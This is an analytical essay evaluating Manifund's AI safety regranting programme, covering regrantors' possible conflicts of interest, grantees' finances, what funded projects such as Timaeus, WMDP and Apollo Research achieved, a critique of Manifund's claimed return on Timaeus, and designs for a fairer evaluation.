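Ethan Perez of Anthropic joined later and gave $110,000. He and Nanda together directed about 28% of the cycle's money, over half of which went to Forethought. Both also supported Transluce's work on public oversight of AI, which doesn't look like an attempt to protect their employers from scrutiny. Judging by the titles, neither gave money to an AI company or to a campaign for a moratorium. But two people's choices can't show whether working at an AI company makes someone less likely to fund its critics.

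Nanda also spent only about $49,000, or 11% of his total, on his own field of interpretability and closely related work, even on a generous reading of the grant titles. One of those grants, for $19,000, has "MATS 10.0 Neel" in its title, so it probably went to people he was mentoring.

Becker's grants are better evidence that a workplace can influence funding. Nearly two-thirds of his money went to Sean Peters and Lyptus. His METR colleagues recommended them, and their main study extended METR's method. Becker became a regrantor before he joined METR in 2025, and his earlier grants covered subjects such as AI consciousness and China. But his interests may have changed before his job did, and his larger budget may have made different projects possible. METR may only have helped him find a good researcher.

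Hobbhahn's choices also fit his employer's field. Apollo tests AI systems for scheming, and eight of his ten grants, worth about $48,000 of his $83,000, appear to concern testing or deceptive and unusual behaviour in models. An expert can be expected to fund what he understands, so this doesn't show that Apollo told him what to support.

Organisations can also depend on AI companies' cooperation. In her 2023 comment, Elmore wrote that several people had told her they were afraid to do things AI companies disliked, because the companies might then stop cooperating with their organisations or with ARC, the research centre from which METR later separated. This is second-hand testimony from someone arguing for outside pressure on the companies, and it does not concern regrants.

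Manifund's record shows only the grants that regrantors made. To test employers' influence properly, a researcher would also need to know which proposals each regrantor read and rejected. The researcher could then compare how company employees and others judged the same proposals, or how regrantors' decisions changed when they moved jobs.

### Living on small grants

Researchers who depend on small grants can often choose their topics but have little security. When his money ran out in 2024, Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, operations and fundraising for Neuronpedia. He requested $250,000 for a year, and expected to pay about $90,000 of it in taxes and to have $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs. He considered the request close to the minimum needed to keep the site running.

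Bloom was more comfortable, but worried about computing costs. Training a dozen sparse autoencoders on a small model would cost about $400, and he thought he might need two to five times his yearly budget of $10,000. He would rather have been given access to computers than a large sum to spend on them, which he would find stressful.

When Ruthenis published his research agenda in September 2025, he was looking for additional funders to give $1,000 or more. Larsen's $40,000 arrived about two months later. On his LessWrong profile, Ruthenis also offered to pay people $5 to $100 for finding flaws in the agenda. Independent researchers have no colleagues whose job includes criticising their work, so even a small grant may have to cover criticism as well as rent.

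These accounts come from people who found funding or were still looking for it. People who leave the field have less reason to write about their experience. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is an older exception and describes a researcher's four-year attempt to enter the field. He had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible. He felt that people had treated him well and didn't think anyone else should have acted differently.

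## What the funded projects achieved

Manifund's 2026 appeal for donations named six successes among the 201 projects its regrantors have funded since 2023. Manifund argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", because it expects a few grants to produce most of the benefit. Other sources confirm many of the later results, but it is much harder to tell how much the regrants contributed to them.

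### What became of five grants

The table covers five of the six. The sixth was a pair of grants to Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom. Interpretability researchers now use their software.

| Project | Regrants | Other funding at the time | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | None secured | Several papers, then a merger into Resolution |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | $4,820 from smaller donors | A paper, then a new organisation, Eleos AI |
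| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | None listed | A widely used test of hazardous knowledge |
| ChinaTalk | about $38,000, 2023–24 | Subscriptions and some advertising | A larger team and several institutional funders |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2 million | About 40 staff, and tests for AI companies |

Long's grant was the smallest of the five. Long asked for five weeks' salary in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*. Joel Becker based the amount on the time Long was spending on media requests and job applications, which came to 100 hours over the five weeks. Becker rounded this up to 120 hours and paid $60 an hour. He doubted that Long really needed the money, and thought he could change only part of how Long spent his time. He also disclosed that he and Long had been housemates.

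In a late update on Manifund, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He had finished a paper with Ethan Perez on using AI systems' reports about themselves to judge their moral status, and the work had grown into a small research programme. He had started writing the paper before the grant, so the money probably sped it up. He didn't mention the strategy document he had also promised.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, confirms that Long founded Eleos AI. According to Manifund, Eleos has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to the model's welfare. Little of this can be credited to the grant, which covered five weeks of pay, because Long was an established expert and started Eleos a year later. But $7,200 was a low price even for finishing one useful paper sooner.

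WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers use it to test unlearning, which means removing such knowledge from a trained model. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, recommended $280,000 for the project. Manifund paid $190,000 because that was all regrantors had left to give, according to Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*. The finished set has 3,668 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop, so the regrant could have covered most of that.

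*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in research on unlearning. It is unclear whether the project needed the grant, because CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* describes the benchmark as a partnership with the data company Scale AI, and either organisation might have found the money. Hendrycks, who recommended the grant, also advised the project and co-wrote the paper. He disclosed part of this involvement when he made the recommendation. A good benchmark helps researchers compare methods, but it makes AI safer only if companies use those methods on the models they release.

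ChinaTalk had no outside funding when it applied for $150,000 for its main project, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*. The request included $85,000 for a full-time fellow on China and AI safety. Payments to its founder, Schneider, total $37,567, about a quarter of the request and not enough to hire the fellow. When Becker offered another $5,000, he wrote that he had become "more bearish" but still broadly agreed with his original reasons.

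ChinaTalk had about 26,000 subscribers at the time of its first grant and 51,000 by April 2025, an increase of 96% in nearly two years. Its audience had grown by 140% in the year before the proposal, so the newsletter would probably have grown without the grant. The grants ChinaTalk later received from other funders are better evidence for Becker's judgement. It lists Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Anthropic, among others.

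Manifund considers Apollo Research a less exciting example because others had already given it $2 million. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) describes a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June, two months before the first regrants. Its *Apollo Research General Support* reports a further $2,178,700 later. The regrants made up about 14% of Apollo's early funding.

Several funders can claim the same success. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes of a $30,103 stipend that Hobbhahn received in July 2022, a year before Manifund's regrants. If every funder credited its own grant with all of Apollo's work, their combined totals would count that work several times.

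### What Timaeus found

Manifund's main example is Timaeus. In August 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues asked for six months' funding to find out whether developmental interpretability was workable. The idea is that structure forms inside a neural network at particular transitions during training, so watching those transitions could help researchers understand the finished network. They wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had no other funding yet but had applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

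The team did most of what it had planned. Hoogland's final report on Manifund links to papers on the two types of model the team had proposed to study first. He considered the project "a major success", although the team had not yet sorted the networks' weights by their role in each transition. Timaeus' next proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, reports that the team found sharp transitions in simple models but more gradual stages in larger ones. The team detected both using the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity.

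These are the researchers' own assessments. Adam Gleave thought the team had worked well and supported its next project, but he asked people not to rely on his opinion of the research because he hadn't had time to evaluate it in depth. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks turn out to explain little. He was also an informal adviser to Timaeus, and his organisation provided Hoogland's office space.

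### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund (2026) has argued that its first grants to Timaeus were worth more than all the money its regrantors had ever given, which it put at $5.2 million. The argument treats Timaeus as a start-up and its donors as investors. Timaeus merged in 2026 into Resolution, a new research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that sum and compares it with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

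$160 million × 0.20 = $32 million

$32 million / $599,700 = 53

$143,000 × 53 = $7.6 million

The regrantors' stake in Timaeus might have been worth $7.6 million if charities had shares and Timaeus's value had grown in proportion to the money it raised each year. Nobody has paid Manifund that amount.

The 20% share for Timaeus is a guess. It looks low by headcount, because four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus and three from the UK's AI Security Institute. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving", who came from the institute. A fair share would depend on how much Irving could have raised without Timaeus. If he could have raised $150 million, Timaeus added $10 million, or about 6% of the total.

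The full $160 million isn't certain either. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

Manifund's method also doesn't account for dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller share of it. Before the Resolution grant, Timaeus raised more money in 2024 and 2025, including about $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving. If it had sold 20% of itself in each of the three later years, the first donors would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share. The table shows what the $143,000 would be worth under different assumptions.

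| Assumptions | Timaeus gets 5% of the credit | Timaeus gets 20% of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full $160 million, no dilution | $1.9M | $7.6M |
| $108 million base, no dilution | $1.3M | $5.2M |
| Full $160 million, diluted | $1.0M | $3.9M |
| $108 million base, diluted | $0.7M | $2.6M |

The stake is clearly worth more than the programme cost only under Manifund's own assumptions. Even with the full grant and no dilution, Timaeus needs about 14% of the credit for the claim to hold. But the stake is worth several times its own cost in every row, so these objections lower the supposed return without making the grant look bad.

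Part of the rise also comes from growth in AI safety funding as a whole. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. Dividing Manifund's multiple of 53 by six gives about nine, which comes closer to measuring how well the regrantors chose. Even an average group that survived those years could probably have raised much more in 2026 than at the start.

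A bigger problem with measuring achievement by grant size is that a grant is a cost. Investors can value a company by the profits they expect, whereas the $160 million is what Resolution will spend on trying to make AI safer. Resolution acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail. If they do, a larger grant will mean a larger loss. Coefficient Giving also calls the amount it gives a proxy, and says its goal is progress on the problems rather than moving money.

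The grant is still some evidence of quality, because Coefficient Giving, an experienced funder, made its largest AI safety grant to a team that included most of Timaeus's leaders. But Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that the decision took six weeks and that Resolution was about a month old when it announced the money. The new organisation had hardly any results, so Coefficient Giving must have judged the people, their earlier work and their plans.

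Another funder might have paid for the first six months instead. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023. If there was an 80% chance that Timaeus would have started anyway, a few months later, the regrantors could claim 20% of the $7.6 million, or about $1.5 million, plus the value of the earlier start. If only 5% of the Resolution grant is credited to Timaeus, the $1.5 million falls to about $400,000. Hoogland has said that the money let the team begin months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" that public backing from Manifund's regrantors helped it win the SFF grant. If so, we can't conclude from the SFF grant that Timaeus would have done as well without the regrantors.

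Those months may be the regrantors' most valuable contribution, but a similar grant might save less time now. Coefficient Giving now needs fewer people to approve a typical grant, and it recently approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It still expects to turn down many good proposals, and a small, unknown team may have trouble getting a first conversation.

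### Grants that fitted less well

In April 2025 Manifund published a more balanced review of its past grants, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025). It discusses three regrants that Richardson admired and three that he thought suited the programme less well. He had recently joined Manifund's staff and described his judgements as low-confidence. He also asked readers to fund the 2025 programme, so the review wasn't an independent evaluation.

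The three grants Richardson admired went to Timaeus, ChinaTalk and the *Shallow Review* of AI safety research. He admitted he wasn't well placed to judge the research behind Timaeus, and thought it would probably have found its later funding without the grant. The 2024 *Shallow Review* got about half as many upvotes as the previous edition. Neel Nanda, who had helped pay for it, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

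The largest of the other three grants was $250,000 for AI Frontiers, a site for articles about AI safety. Hendrycks gave it from his regranting budget, although CAIS ran the site and he became its editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the articles but pointed out that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could give to CAIS directly. Regranting is supposed to let donors use an expert's judgement of other people's projects. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, partly because the site had been running for only two weeks, and suggested WMDP as a better example.

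Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders couldn't learn much from it, and Epoch already had large grants from elsewhere. Richardson also worried that companies could use such benchmarks to make AI more capable. He didn't know whether this one would, and the lack of public information made it hard to find out.

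Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson worried that its leaders were too inexperienced to expand it so quickly. Gleave defended the grant, arguing that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any influence in the EU, and that it had few other sources of funding because it couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy.

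These three grants came to $550,000, almost three times what regrantors gave to the three projects Richardson admired. They made up about 18% of the $3.1 million that regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. Richardson complained that donors could have made these grants in other ways, so they were weak evidence for having regrantors. He didn't claim that any of them had failed.

Austin Chen noticed that all three were large grants from a single, very busy regrantor to an organisation that already had plenty of money. He didn't think this made them bad, and the later list of successes supports his view, since WMDP also received a large grant from one busy regrantor and Apollo was already well funded. Manifund may be able to use the pattern to decide where regranting adds something, but it doesn't reliably separate good projects from poor ones.

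### Work that stopped or changed

Timaeus gave one of the frankest accounts of unfinished work. After its first project, the team sought $670,000 for four studies and received $80,680, or 12%. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped.

The team never built its planned tool for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also didn't carry out its planned study of many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting round a model's safeguards with a long series of examples, though it worked on related questions. It did research towards a new kind of safety test but didn't publish the main project. The remaining study, on whether training favours simple solutions that might be deceptive, produced a position paper and led to further work. Other funders supported much of this research.

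Timaeus could hardly have completed all four with an eighth of the budget. The report is useful because Hoogland explains what happened to each one. For example, he notes that someone else independently completed a similar project on backdoors, and that other researchers had taken up key ideas behind the unpublished work. This suggests that others might have made some of the same progress without Timaeus, and later funders can use it to avoid paying for those ideas again.

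Lyptus Research also shelved a study, and Neuronpedia dropped its original game. All three groups later did work that other people valued, so funders had a reason to keep following them. Projects that produced nothing are harder to find, because many grantees have posted no public report. Manifund doesn't seem to have counted how many of its projects failed.

Nobody seems to have evaluated the programme independently. Outside judgements of individual projects come mainly from conferences and later funders. The reviewers who accepted the WMDP paper had to judge the quality of the research, but they didn't have to consider whether it was the best use of $190,000. A later funder comes closer to judging whether the money was well spent, but the first funder's endorsement can influence its decision.

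### Why a list of winners isn't enough

Manifund chose its list of successes by asking an AI system, Claude, to rank its regrants after their outcomes were known. It listed those ranked 1 to 5 and 8. This is a reasonable way to find good stories, but almost any programme with enough grants could produce such a list.

Suppose every project has a 3% chance of becoming an impressive success, whoever picks it. Among 201 projects, six would be expected to succeed, and the chance of at least one success is

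1 − 0.97²⁰¹ = 99.8%

A better programme with a 6% success rate would have about 12. If both published their best six, donors couldn't tell them apart.

The biggest successes still deserve attention. If one project in a hundred does more good than all the others together, a funder with 99 failures and one such success has done well. But a donor choosing between regranting and a committee needs to know how many big successes each would find with the same money. The six grants on Manifund's list cost about $740,000, or 15% of everything its regrantors had given, so the comparison also depends on what the other 85% achieved.

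### How to run a fair test

Manifund could begin an evaluation with every regrant made in 2023, including the little-known ones. Researchers would find out what each grantee promised, what they finished and what happened next. It would be most useful to compare these projects with ones that almost received money, such as those that had offers but missed their funding minimum. At the end of 2023, Manifund turned down two grants because it had run out of money, not because the proposals were poor. Two cases are far too few for a reliable comparison, but they would be a good place to start.

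Comparing regrantors with a committee is harder in retrospect, because anyone who reads the Timaeus proposal now probably knows about the $160 million. A better test would give a committee new proposals and the same budget as the regrantors, without showing it their choices. The test would compare the projects that only one group chose, since those chosen by both can't show which method is better. A donor would have to fund both sets, because otherwise the committee's favourites might fail simply for lack of money.

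The organisers should decide what will count as success before the grants go out. After a year, they could check whether the grantee finished the work or had a good reason to change it. After three years, experts who don't know which group chose each project could judge how useful the results were. Later fundraising shouldn't be the main measure, because Manifund's public endorsements may help its grantees raise money even if their research is no better.

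The test would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Manifund's regrantors funded 88 projects in the whole 2025 cycle. With 88 in each group, the true rates would have to be about 10% and 26% for the same chance of detection. If one project in a hundred is a very large success, even 200 projects would include only about two, so the test could compare ordinary results but couldn't show which method finds more of the very large successes.

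Evaluating 400 projects would cost $60,000 if three experts each spent an hour on every project, at $50 an hour. That is about 1% of what Manifund's regrantors have given since 2023. Finding enough experts with no connection to the projects might be harder than paying them.

### Asking grantees afterwards

A survey like the one Fast Grants ran, or the short forms that ACX Grants proposed, would be quicker and cheaper. Filling in a 15-minute form for all 201 of Manifund's projects would take about 50 hours in total, and the form could reach people who have never posted an update.

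The results would depend heavily on the response rate. Suppose 60% of grantees answer, and 64% of those say the grant was essential, the same share as in the Fast Grants survey. The true share could then be anywhere from 38%, if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, to 78%, if they would all have said yes. With a 90% response rate, the range narrows to between 58% and 68%. Grantees whose projects failed may be the least likely to answer, so a funder should follow up with people who don't reply rather than only send the form to more people.

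Even with complete replies, grantees can only guess what would have happened without the money, whereas rejected applicants know what happened to them. If most applicants who were narrowly rejected found other funding within a few months, the main benefit of a regrant was probably speed. If most gave up, regrantors were probably funding work that nobody else would have.
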